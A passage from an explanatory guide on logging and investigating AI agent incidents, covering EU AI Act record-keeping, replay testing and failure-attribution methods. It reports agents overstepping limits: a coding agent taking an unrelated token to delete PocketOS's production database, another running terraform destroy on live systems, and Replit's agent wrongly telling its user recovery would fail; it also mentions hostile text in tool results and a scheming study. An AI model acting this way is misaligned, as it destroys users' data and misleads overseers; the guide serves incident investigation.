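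Two further articles of the Act cover storage. Article 19, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control. A provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, which for a support agent would be the software firm, even if another company trained the model. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers in paragraph 6. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

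Six months is therefore the minimum retention period, and a system whose harms appear slowly needs a longer one. The words "under their control" also matter for agents, because if the software firm hosts the scaffold and the shop sees only a dashboard, most of the log may be under the firm's control. The shop's contract should state who keeps which logs and how the shop can get a copy.

No list in Article 12 includes reasoning traces, prompts, tool calls or approvals. The article specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The text doesn't require companies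 to log reasoning as such, and a company that logs inputs, actions and results has a good case that it complies. A regulator could still argue that, for a particular agent, nobody can identify a risk without its stated reasons.

### Which agents count as high-risk

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what the provider intends it for, not on its being an agent. *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, describes two routes into the category. One covers AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of such products, for example in medical devices. The other covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), these areas include employment, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that not every system in those areas qualifies.

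| Agent | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pays refunds for an online shop | No, the list does not cover refunds |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes |
| Decides who receives a public benefit | Yes |
| Sorts incoming benefit claims by document type | Perhaps not, if this is only a narrow procedural task |
| Writes software for an ordinary business | No |

The fourth row reflects an exemption for listed systems that do only a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already completed. Under Article 6, as published by Mishcon de Reya, the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and a provider who relies on it must document the assessment. An agent with broad tools and memory will be harder to limit to a "narrow" task than a simple classifier.

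Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the Commission's draft guidance from May 2026, notes that the guidance also covers complex and agentic systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

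A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by changing what an agent is for. If the shop gave its support agent new instructions and used it to screen job applicants, the shop would become the provider of a high-risk system and have to meet Articles 12 and 19 itself. Under the Act as amended, the software firm would have to give the shop documentation and technical access, unless the firm had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A buyer should check for that clause before repurposing an agent.

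### The postponed dates

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them from August 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It did not change the wording of the logging articles.

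Some systems will have longer, or lighter duties:

- A system already on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly. An agent that gets new tools and a new model every few months is unlikely to stay exempt for long, though whether a new model alone is a significant change is open to argument.
- Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.
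- For some regulated products, the Commission can limit the logging duties where product law already gives equal protection. It has to specify these cases by 2 August 2027.
- Machinery leaves the direct scope of the high-risk rules, but the Commission has to write matching requirements, including the one on keeping logs, into machinery law.

The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents the office considers necessary to assess compliance, much like a court's preservation order. This power covers only systems the office supervises directly. According to Cooley, these include systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, so an agent sold by the company that trained its model could be covered. The office has five years from an infringement to act, so a company that deletes everything after six months may meet the minimum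 retention period but have no records to defend itself with in year four.

### The two logging standards

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards, and two are in development. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems. prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it and ties it to Article 12. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

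*Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) reported that neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 was final in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 was then a final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, now refers to it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that the international text is complete or nearly so, but the European version is still a final draft. The European committee CEN opened prEN 18229-1 for comment in May 2026. It forecasts publication of both European texts for May and June 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the first deadline if the schedule holds.

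CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, bases the choice of which events to log on risk. It lists inputs, outputs, decisions, errors and surrounding conditions as things a log can include, but does not mention reasoning traces. It also lists stored or external data that the system acquires and uses as a possible source of log entries, which would cover the search that found the outdated note. The technical documentation must justify the choice of events and any limits on storage, set out the retention policy, and explain what the system does when the log's memory is full. This last requirement is important for an agent that can pay out money, because if the scaffold keeps running with a full log, nobody can later explain the payments it makes.

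The two drafts differ on retention. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by a German engineering association, the international draft reserves long-term storage for logs that a company needs for regulatory or legal purposes. The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is stricter about irreversible harm and requires the company to keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. A company can satisfy both, since a duty to keep logs under the European standard would count as a regulatory purpose. But it would have to estimate how long each kind of irreversible harm goes undetected, and few companies have data on that.

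The European draft also shows that a log can meet legal requirements without containing what an investigator needs. It defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The refund agent would pass, because it was the approved version and paying refunds was its purpose. Its log could satisfy that definition without containing the note that led it to send the €240 to customer 2963.

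### A rule for American brokers

Outside the EU, older record-keeping rules can apply to AI agents even if they don't mention AI. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires firms that trade securities for clients to keep copies of communications relating to their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. The rule applies regardless of who or what wrote the message, so if an agent emails a client about an order, the firm has to keep the email as it would keep an employee's.

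The firm must store electronic records either in write-once form or in a system with an audit trail that logs every change and deletion, when it was made, and by whom. This is stricter than the AI Act, which sets a retention period but no storage format. The rule also covers communications within the firm. It is unsettled whether that includes messages between two of its agents, so a cautious firm would keep those too. The rule does not mention reasoning traces, but a firm that lets staff read and act on them would find it harder to argue that they are not business records.

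### A sample schedule

The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the shop can choose most of its periods itself. This schedule would suit it:

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short entry for every run: times, versions, tool names, errors | 13 months | Lets the shop compare a month with the same month a year earlier |
| Full content of runs that only read and answer | 30 days | Most complaints arrive by then |
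| Full content of runs with side effects, including input contexts and tool results | 12 months | Covers late complaints and the yearly accounts |
| Reasoning summaries and encrypted blocks | As long as the rest of the run's content | They are hard to judge without the inputs |
| Each side effect: arguments, credential, approval, result | Until claims expire, about 3 to 4 years | Small, and central to most disputes |
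| Runs that wrote a note the agent can still read | Until the note is gone, plus 12 months | The note may cause harm much later |
| Instructions, tool definitions, policies, scaffold versions | As long as any record refers to them | Old runs make no sense without them |
| Hash chain and outside deposits | As long as the longest-kept record they cover | Needed to check that record |
| Anything under complaint, dispute or official order | Until the matter ends | Legal hold |

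A high-risk agent's automatic logs would all have to be kept for at least six months, so the 30 days in the second row would be too short for any content in those logs. A health or counselling service might shorten the period in the third row, and bookkeeping law may require the shop to keep the record of the payment itself for longer than the table shows.

The schedule is also cheap. If 5% of the 100,000 daily runs have side effects and the company stores each piece of text once, keeping those runs for a year and the others for 30 days takes about 1.9 TB, or $43 a month at the rate used above. Runs that wrote notes and runs under a legal hold would add to this, but the bill would stay far below the $8,600 for a year of full copies.

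## Investigating an incident from the record

On 28 September, two weeks after asking for the refund, customer 1107 writes to the shop again to ask where the €240 is. The order's status is "refunded" and the payment system lists a completed payment, so nobody at the shop can yet explain what went wrong. An investigator would proceed in this order:

1. Stop deletion and preserve copies of the records.
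2. Establish the harmful side effect and its time, using a source other than the agent.
3. Find the tool call that caused it.
4. Walk back through the inputs to that call.
5. List rival explanations and work out what the record would contain if each were true.
6. Test the explanations that survive by replay.
7. Write findings that separate what the record contains from what the investigator inferred.

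### Preserving the evidence

The shop first preserves the records, because some disappear within weeks. It puts a legal hold on the run, its encryption keys and every stored version of the customer notes. The hold also covers the instructions, tool definitions and refund policy in force on 14 September. The shop asks the software firm and the model's provider to keep what they have. If the provider deletes inputs after 30 days, its copy will be gone by 14 October.

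The investigator then exports a copy of the run, checks it against the hash the shop stored externally on 14 September, and records who made the copy and when. All further work uses the copy.

Well-meant attempts to fix or understand the problem can destroy evidence, so the investigator should first save the note about account 70-3318 and the agent's session. Correcting the note would keep it from misdirecting another refund, but if the shop keeps no old versions of its notes, the correction would also overwrite the most important piece of evidence. Asking the agent why it paid the wrong account adds text to the session and may cause the scaffold to summarize older messages. If the agent is still paying refunds, the shop can suspend its payment credential, which stops further harm without altering the log.

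### From the payment back to the note

The agent told customer 1107 in its closing message that the money was on its way. That message isn't evidence of a payment, so the investigator checks the payment system. It lists payment P-77120 for order 4821, which sent €240 to account 70-3318. That account belongs to customer 2963, so the money went to the wrong person. After converting the payment's time to UTC and correcting for any difference between the clocks, the investigator places the payment between 10:42:29 and 10:42:33.

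The payment is labeled with the identifier `run-0914-0388`, step 5, which points to the tool call that caused it. That was the only call in the run that moved money.

The wrong element in that call is the account number, so the investigator searches the whole run for "70-3318", starting from the payment and working backwards:

| Part of the run | Does 70-3318 appear? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
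| Step 5, payment | In the model's request, the call as sent and the payment record | Neither the scaffold nor the payment system changed the number |
| Step 4, account check | In the model's request | The model already had the number |
| Step 3, search of the notes | In the result, but not in the request | The number entered the run here |
| Step 2, refund policy | No | The policy was not the source |
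| Step 1, order lookup | No | The order was not the source |
| Customer's message | No | The customer did not supply it |

The input context for step 5 contains the full note, dated 3 November 2025. To judge the note, the investigator needs two records from outside the run. The history of the notes shows which employee wrote it. The account history shows that 70-3318 belonged to customer 1107 when the employee wrote the note but moved to customer 2963 in the spring renumbering, so the note was out of date by the time the agent read it.

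An investigation that stops at the harmful call may miss what led to it. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a study of how earlier turns affect a conversation, points out that the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the one that did most to determine the outcome.

A case from February 2026 illustrates this. The owner of an online course platform, alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, destroyed the platform's servers and database, which held two and a half years of students' work. The agent ran `terraform destroy`, a command that removes everything on a list called the state file. The owner expected it to remove only some duplicate resources from earlier that evening. But the agent had unpacked an archive from the owner's old computer and replaced the current state file with an older one, which listed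 the real platform. The owner hadn't noticed. An investigator who looked only at the last command would see a reckless deletion, while the replacement of the file explains how a cleanup reached the live system. (Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a surviving snapshot and restored the database about 24 hours later.)

How far back to trace an incident depends on who can fix each cause. In the refund case, the causes extend beyond the agent's run to the renumbering project, which changed the account numbers but left the old ones in employees' notes. The shop can fix that, so tracing the incident back that far is useful.

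### Testing rival explanations against the record

By now the outdated note looks like the obvious cause, and an investigator who has found an obvious cause tends to stop considering others. It helps to write the alternatives down, each with the evidence it would have left:

| Explanation | What the record would contain | What it does contain |
|---|---|---|
| The customer gave the wrong account | The number in a message from the customer | Only the order number |
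| The model invented the number | No source for it before step 4 | The note, at step 3 |
| A fraudster planted the note | An outside author, or an account that never belonged to the buyer | An employee's note, correct at the time |
| The software changed the number on the way | Different numbers in the request and the payment | The same number throughout |
| The model disobeyed an instruction to confirm the account | Such an instruction in the input context | Only "pay to the customer's payout account" |
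| The note was outdated and nothing checked the owner | An old note, and a check that returned no owner | Both |

Only the last explanation fits, but the payment also needed a credential that could send money to any account. The investigator can test the credential without the model by using it in a test system to send a made-up customer's refund to someone else's account and checking whether the payment system accepts it.

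Testing the note's effect on the model is harder. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that someone reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. For its census, two language models sorted 41 papers on agent failures by method. One model found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and let the same agent continue from it, and the other found three.

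### Replaying the refund

*ReplayRCA* (2026) sets out a careful procedure for such a test. It repeats every recorded action up to the chosen point and confirms that each result matches the original byte for byte. It then replaces one action and lets the same model, with the same settings, continue until it finishes or runs out of steps. It also runs a placebo, in which the agent's original action goes through the same restart. The placebo is necessary because an agent may do better on a second attempt simply because its output is random.

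In the refund case, the investigator changes a tool result instead of an action, restarts the agent just after step 3, and replaces the payment tool with a dummy. The replay has to use the model version that answered on 14 September. If the provider has withdrawn that version, the replay tests a different model, and the investigator has to say so in the findings.

The environment is usually the hardest part to rebuild. If the note contains a different account number, the agent will check a different account at step 4, and the log has no result for that call. The investigator therefore needs a working copy of the shop's data as it was that morning. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step and reruns everything after it, executing the later steps where it can and predicting their results where it can't. A predicted result is weaker evidence than an executed one, so the findings should distinguish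 them.

The investigator runs three versions 20 times each, with these invented results:

| Note in the result of step 3 | Paid customer 2963 | Paid customer 1107 | Paid nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrected to customer 1107's current account | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the note corrected, the agent pays the right person every time, which supports the explanation. But part of this result was almost certain in advance, since the model could hardly guess account 70-3318 without the note. The runs with no note are more informative, because the agent could have looked for an account another way but asked the customer in all 20 runs. A missing note is therefore safer than an outdated one, so the shop should delete payout details from its notes whenever it renumbers accounts.

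In the earlier replays, the agent also paid the wrong person in only 1 of 20 runs when the account check returned the owner. The wrong payment therefore required both an outdated note and a check that omitted the owner, so it makes little sense to call either one the real cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, to divide responsibility between steps that interact. For the shop, the ownership check is the more useful repair because it would catch the next wrong account number whatever its source, which cleaning up the notes would not do.

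Replay is more useful for testing an explanation than for finding one. In the TraceElephant tests, it improved accuracy in locating the decisive step by only about three percentage points.

### Why one replay proves little

Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in half its runs, whatever the note contains. An investigator who doesn't know this runs it once with the original note and once with the corrected one:

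```
chance that the run with the original note fails       = 0.5
chance that the run with the corrected note succeeds   = 0.5
chance of both                                         = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
```

With a single rerun, a correction that had no effect would appear to have fixed the problem in one investigation out of four. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore reruns a step many times and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts.

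With 20 runs of each version, the investigator can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. These figures come from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small groups:

| Failures with the original | Failures with the change | How often chance alone gives such a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 | About 1 time in 3 |
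| 10 of 20 | 3 of 20 | About 1 time in 25 |
| 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Less than 1 time in a billion |

A drop from 10 failures to 6 looks like progress but could easily be luck. The refund result could not.

An agent can complete 20 runs without a failure even if the repair is incomplete. If it still fails 14% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of doing so (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). An investigator can show with 20 runs that the note mattered, but the shop needs many more before it can promise that refunds are safe.

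Rare failures are hard to investigate by replay. If an agent goes wrong once in a hundred runs, 20 unchanged replays will probably all succeed (the chance is 82%), leaving the investigator with no failures to compare the changed version against. The investigator can run hundreds of replays, or restart just before the suspect step, when more of the conditions for the failure are already in place. Restarting from an early step also regenerates every later step, which can make the early step appear more influential than it was. *Causal Agent Replay* has a rule to correct for this, though its validation used artificial cases with known causes.

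### Writing the findings

The shop, the software firm and possibly a court will read the findings, and each may want to challenge a different sentence. The investigator should therefore give the basis for every statement:

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| The agent paid €240 into customer 2963's account | Recorded by the scaffold and the payment system |
| The account number entered the run through a note from November 2025 | Recorded at step 3, with no earlier appearance |
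| The agent took the number from that note | Inferred, because the run contains no other source |
| A current note would have prevented the payment | Tested: 0 of 20 wrong payments, against 19 of 20 |
| An account check that returned the owner would probably have prevented it | Tested: 1 of 20, against 19 of 20 |
| The model gave weight to the note's age, or ignored it | Unknown |
| Nobody updated the notes after the renumbering | Recorded in the notes' history; the reason is unknown |

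The last two rows matter as much as the others because, without them, a reader might assume that the investigator had checked and found nothing. The row about the account check includes the word "probably" because one run still went wrong.

The investigator should also look for other victims by comparing the buyer with the account owner for every refund since the spring. If a report will leave the company, Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted activity logs and making fuller ones available to investigators who need them.

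### Causes that look alike from outside

The refund had an innocent explanation that the record could confirm. Often several causes would produce exactly the same damage. Suppose a company asks an agent to clear out old test files, and afterwards the folder with its customers' contracts is gone. The company sees one missing folder in each of these cases:

| Cause | Sequence in the record | How to test it |
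|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The request mentions only test files; the folder list correctly labels the contracts; the agent deletes them anyway | Replay with a more explicit request |
| Hostile text in a tool result | The agent opens a document that contains an order to delete the contracts; the deletion follows, and nothing before that document mentions them | Replay with the passage removed |
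| Excess permissions | The storage service accepts the deletion from a credential that the company issued for reading reports | Repeat the call in a test account with a narrower credential |
| Tool fault | The agent asks to delete the test folder; the storage service's log shows that the contracts went instead | Send the same call from a script, with no model involved |

The investigator has to check what came immediately before the agent changed direction, and whether the call it sent matches what happened. A tool fault is the easiest cause to recognize if the storage service keeps its own log. Without that log, a tool fault can look like a misread instruction.

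Excess permissions can accompany any of the other causes. They explain why a deletion succeeded, but seldom why the agent attempted it. Investigators should therefore report both, since a narrower credential would have prevented the agent from deleting the contracts, whatever led it to try.

An apparent misreading of an instruction can have two other causes. The scaffold may have dropped the words "test files only" when it shortened the history, as it could have dropped the date of the shop's note. Or the agent may have received and understood the instruction but pursued something else. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that searches public sources for such behaviour, calls the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals inherently blurred. When both explanations are plausible, its scoring favours the first. An investigator should start from the same assumption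 but look for evidence against it, such as attempts to get around a refusal or later steps that hide what happened. The study also warns that incompetence will become a less convincing explanation for some behaviour as models improve.

### PocketOS: the date and the recovery

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database. The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

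According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when a credential didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Crane writes that the request deleted a volume (a virtual disk) and the backups in nine seconds.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane posted about it on Saturday 25 April, said it had happened the previous afternoon, and described 23 April as the day before the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database also give 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* for ABC News, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday. That date comes from confusing the deletion with Crane's post. None of these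 accounts gives the hour of the deletion, which Railway's request log should contain.

Reports of what PocketOS lost also depend on when they were written. When Crane posted, he had only a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) therefore reported that the three months of data since that backup were permanently lost. But Railway recovered the data, and both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said publicly that this took about 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Leib dates Crane's announcement to Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message dated Monday 27 April. Time zones may account for the difference.

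Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer is "back up with all their data". Tom's Hardware reports that the data was restored "apparently in full". No one outside the two companies has published a check of the restored database, so the claim that it is complete depends on their statements.

Abdelwahab also explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard, but that the company keeps further copies elsewhere for disaster recovery. Crane had reasonably concluded from the dashboard and Railway's documentation that the backups were gone, but he was wrong. An investigator should record such a finding as "the dashboard listed no backups", which is still true after the backups are found.

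### What each PocketOS fact rests on

Nobody has published Railway's request log or the agent's complete session, so readers have to rely on Railway's description of its own records and Crane's description of the session.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Railway received a valid request to delete a production volume and carried it out immediately | Provider: Railway's statement, which includes the same command as Crane's post |
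| The token gave access to the whole account | Provider: Railway's statement |
| The data survived and Railway restored it | Provider: Railway's statement, confirmed by Crane |
| The agent was working in staging and met a credential problem | Transcript, as Crane reports it |
| It took the token from a file unrelated to the task | Transcript, as Crane reports it |
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | Transcript, as Crane reports it |
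| The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent's later explanation |
| It deleted the volume in order to fix the credential problem | The agent's later explanation, possibly also the transcript |
| It never checked whether staging and production shared the volume | The agent's later explanation, though a full transcript could confirm it |

Some of these classifications are uncertain because Crane doesn't always say whether a detail came from the session or from the agent's answers afterwards. Futurism noted that his account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself. Railway also states that the token was on the user's machine, but it could hardly have learned this from its own request log. This part of its statement probably depends on Crane, so it may not be independent confirmation.

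The claim about staging matters most for establishing the cause. An investigator could test it by searching the complete session for the volume's identifier, just as the shop searched for account 70-3318. If the agent had copied the identifier from a staging configuration file, a mistaken belief about staging would be plausible. If the identifier had come from a list that labelled the volume "production", the agent had the correct information and either overlooked it or acted against it. The investigator could then replay the session with a dummy version of Railway's interface, 20 times with the label and 20 times without it, and compare the results.

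The session record would also show whether a file or web page had told the agent to delete the volume. None of the accounts mentions hostile text or any search for it. A malfunction at Railway is unlikely, because the interface worked as documented.

The evidence for excess permissions is much better, since Crane and Railway agree that the token he had created to manage web addresses could also delete a database. They disagree about whose fault that was. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including some for a single project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's record of how Crane created the token, and a copy of the page he saw, could resolve much of this disagreement.

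### Hindsight

A reader who knows how a run ended will notice warnings that stood out less at the time. The date on the shop's note seems glaring once the reader knows about the renumbering. The course platform's owner watched the agent propose `terraform destroy` and let it continue, because removing the duplicates with the tool that had created them "looked logical".

The investigator can reduce this bias by reading the run forwards as well as backwards. At each step, a colleague who doesn't know the outcome reads only the input context and writes down what a careful person would do next. If the colleague would also have paid account 70-3318, it is unfair to call the payment an obvious blunder, and a better check is a more promising fix than a warning to be careful.

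### Stopping at the model

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary on its incident monitor, states that the agent misinterpreted a routine task. That may be true, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. This explanation also draws attention away from the token and the interface, about which far more is known.

Such an explanation can miss the API's role, as an earlier case shows. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer was trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes and used the same `volumeDelete` call to delete the one with the production data. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer's account, describes the deletion in the first person and mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that the call deletes a volume immediately and permanently,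 and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the dashboard. A different model might have spared PocketOS, but the next person or program to choose the wrong volume would have had the same problem. Railway has since added the 48-hour period to the call.

Ezell and colleagues treat an agent's errors as the most immediate causes of an incident, and attribute those errors to system and contextual factors, including access the task doesn't require. An investigator who finds a model error should therefore also ask what allowed it to do damage.

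The reverse mistake is to examine only the permissions. By Crane's account, the agent searched for a credential that nobody had given it for the task. A narrower token would have prevented this deletion, but an agent that searches files for credentials may find another one next time.

### Taking the apology as evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent wrote "I violated every principle I was given" and listed failures, such as guessing instead of verifying. Crane presented this answer as a written, on-the-record confession.

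An agent's later explanation of its actions is weak evidence of what it assumed or intended at the time, though the agent can summarize the visible steps accurately if the session is still in its input context.

The agent's admission that it broke rules also needs checking. The rule it quoted forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" (git is a tool for managing versions of code). The agent reasoned that deleting a volume is worse, which is sensible, but the quoted words don't cover a request to a cloud provider. Crane says the agent's rules match Cursor's documented instructions and his own project rules. To establish which rules applied, an investigator would read both sets in the input context for the step that sent the request.

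A chatbot will also apologize for things that never happened. The blog AI Weirdness describes a new conversation, with no history, in which a user told ChatGPT that it had recommended hiring a giraffe as a chief executive. ChatGPT apologized and explained that it had relied too much on charisma and a commanding physical presence. After an ordinary complaint about when to plant radishes, it again apologized and invented a reason for advice it had never given.

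Believing an agent's account of an incident can make the damage worse. In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent admitted to "panicking" and told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data.

An investigator can still question an agent for leads, provided the session is already safe and the questions go to a copy. Asking several fresh copies the same question helps, because an explanation that changes each time deserves little weight. A control question about something that never happened is also useful. For example, the shop could ask its agent why it also cancelled customer 1107's other order, when the record contains no such cancellation. If the agent apologizes and gives a reason, its explanation of the €240 deserves little weight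 too.

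## Using models to search and read run records

The refund was easy to investigate in some ways because a customer complained and the run had only seven steps. Other runs take a hundred steps or more, and some cause harm that nobody reports.

People can't read every run record. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 failed runs. On average, each expert needed 14 minutes for a run of about 8 steps and 31 minutes for one of about 33. Programming runs can be much longer. Those collected for *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) average 120 steps, and *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of agents on very long software projects, has runs of a million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read one of those.

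A company with 100,000 short runs a day would need about 2,900 people reading for eight hours a day to mark every faulty step, at 14 minutes a run. Skimming for trouble is faster, but even at two minutes a run the company would need more than 400 people.

Models can do some of this reading. They can look for the decisive step in a run known to have failed, or search for harmful runs that nobody has reported. A failed run has a step to find, and a wrong answer wastes some of an investigator's time. But most of a day's runs are harmless, so a model searching them for unreported harm can raise many more false alarms than there are harmful runs, even if its error rate is small.

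### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When is the standard test for finding the decisive step in a failed run, which is the step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues published it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 have at most ten steps and come from teams of agents that software assembled for each task. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and have 5 to 130 steps. Three people spent a total of 84 hours labelling the decisive step in each run.

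The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same step by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. On average, it identified the responsible agent most often when it read the whole log at once (53.5%) and the step most often when it read one step at a time (14.2%). On the short runs, reading the whole log at once found the step less often than random guessing would have. On the longest runs, all three methods scored close to zero.

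Those figures are now out of date. In a test reported in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna read runs one step at a time and found the decisive step in 32% of the short runs and 19% of the long ones.

Long runs are hard to diagnose partly because they contain many mistakes. Qi and colleagues had people mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, or 7.6 per run, but only one per run was decisive, and the agent later repaired 62% of the others. A model that looks for any mistake will therefore find many that don't explain the failure.

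### How the 2026 methods work

One way to find errors in a failed run is to compare it with successful runs. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from about 100 successful runs. An open-weight model reads each run and represents each step internally as a list of numbers. A small network learns how these numbers usually change over a successful run, then flags the steps in a failed run whose numbers are furthest from its predictions. The method needs no labelled errors and takes about a second per run, compared with 4 to 40 seconds for asking GPT-4o or GPT-5.

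On tasks like those the method had learned from, 44% of the steps it flagged had contributed to the failure, compared with 22% for GPT-5. It did less well on Who&When, where its three most suspicious steps included the decisive one in 45% of runs. The paper's random baseline, with one guess per run, was right 14% of the time, so three different guesses would include the decisive step in about 41% of runs. When other researchers made the method name a single step, it did little or no better than chance. Flagging unusual steps often picks out harmless ones and can miss errors that look normal.

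Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, also look for unusual steps but have a language model identify the decisive one. Their filter, DuoTrace, gives the model only the most unusual 20% of the steps, together with the step that triggered each one and the steps it triggered. The filter improved all six judging methods they tried. The best method, which gives the model patterns from earlier errors, found 50% of the decisive steps across all of Who&When, up from 42% without the filter. However, the filter could drop a decisive step that looks ordinary, such as the refund agent's lookup of account 70-3318.

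The method of Qi and colleagues follows each error from its origin to its effect:

1. A model looks for conflicts between what the agent said or did at a step and the instructions, the earlier history or the step itself. It has to quote both sides of the conflict, or the method discards the finding.
2. The method groups conflicts about the same fact, so that an error the agent repeats counts once.
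3. It checks whether the agent later corrected the error, and whether the error left a lasting effect, such as a wrong order or a repair that used up more than half the run.
4. From the errors with a lasting effect, a model picks the one that best explains the failure.

Across seven sets of runs, this method found the decisive step 34% of the time on average, compared with 31% for simply asking Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the programming runs of about 120 steps, it found the step 24% of the time, compared with 17% for the best plain prompt.

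Requiring two quotations makes the findings easy to check, but a model can then report a conflict only if the log contains both conflicting passages. The refund agent never saw who owned the account, so nothing it read contradicted the payment, and a model that reads only the agent's conversation will find no conflict to quote.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns to locate errors from failed runs in which nobody has marked the error. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the common patterns in a model's internal numbers mainly reflect ordinary behaviour. The method gives a high error score to steps that fit selected patterns poorly.

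The highest score often goes to the wrong step, because one early slip can lead to error messages and failed retries that look much worse than the slip itself. The method therefore passes suspicion backwards. It measures how much attention the model pays to each earlier step while reading a later one, and uses these weights to average the later steps' scores:

```
total score = own score + 0.6 × weighted average of later scores
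```

Suppose an agent searches for a sales figure from the wrong year, opens the report it finds, and gives a wrong answer. Opening the report depends entirely on the search. The answer depends 80% on the search and 20% on opening the report. With invented scores:

| Step | Own score | Weighted average of later scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for the wrong year | 0.8 | (1.0 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) / 1.8 = 0.68 | 1.21 |
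| 2. Opens the report | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 3. Gives the wrong answer | 0.9 | none | 0.90 |

The final answer has the worst individual score, but using the total correctly identifies the search instead. On the short runs of Who&When, this correction raised accuracy from 39% to 48%. The method still needs some labelled runs to choose its settings, such as the 0.6.

### Whether the accuracy is good enough

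This is how often each method names the exact decisive step on Who&When:

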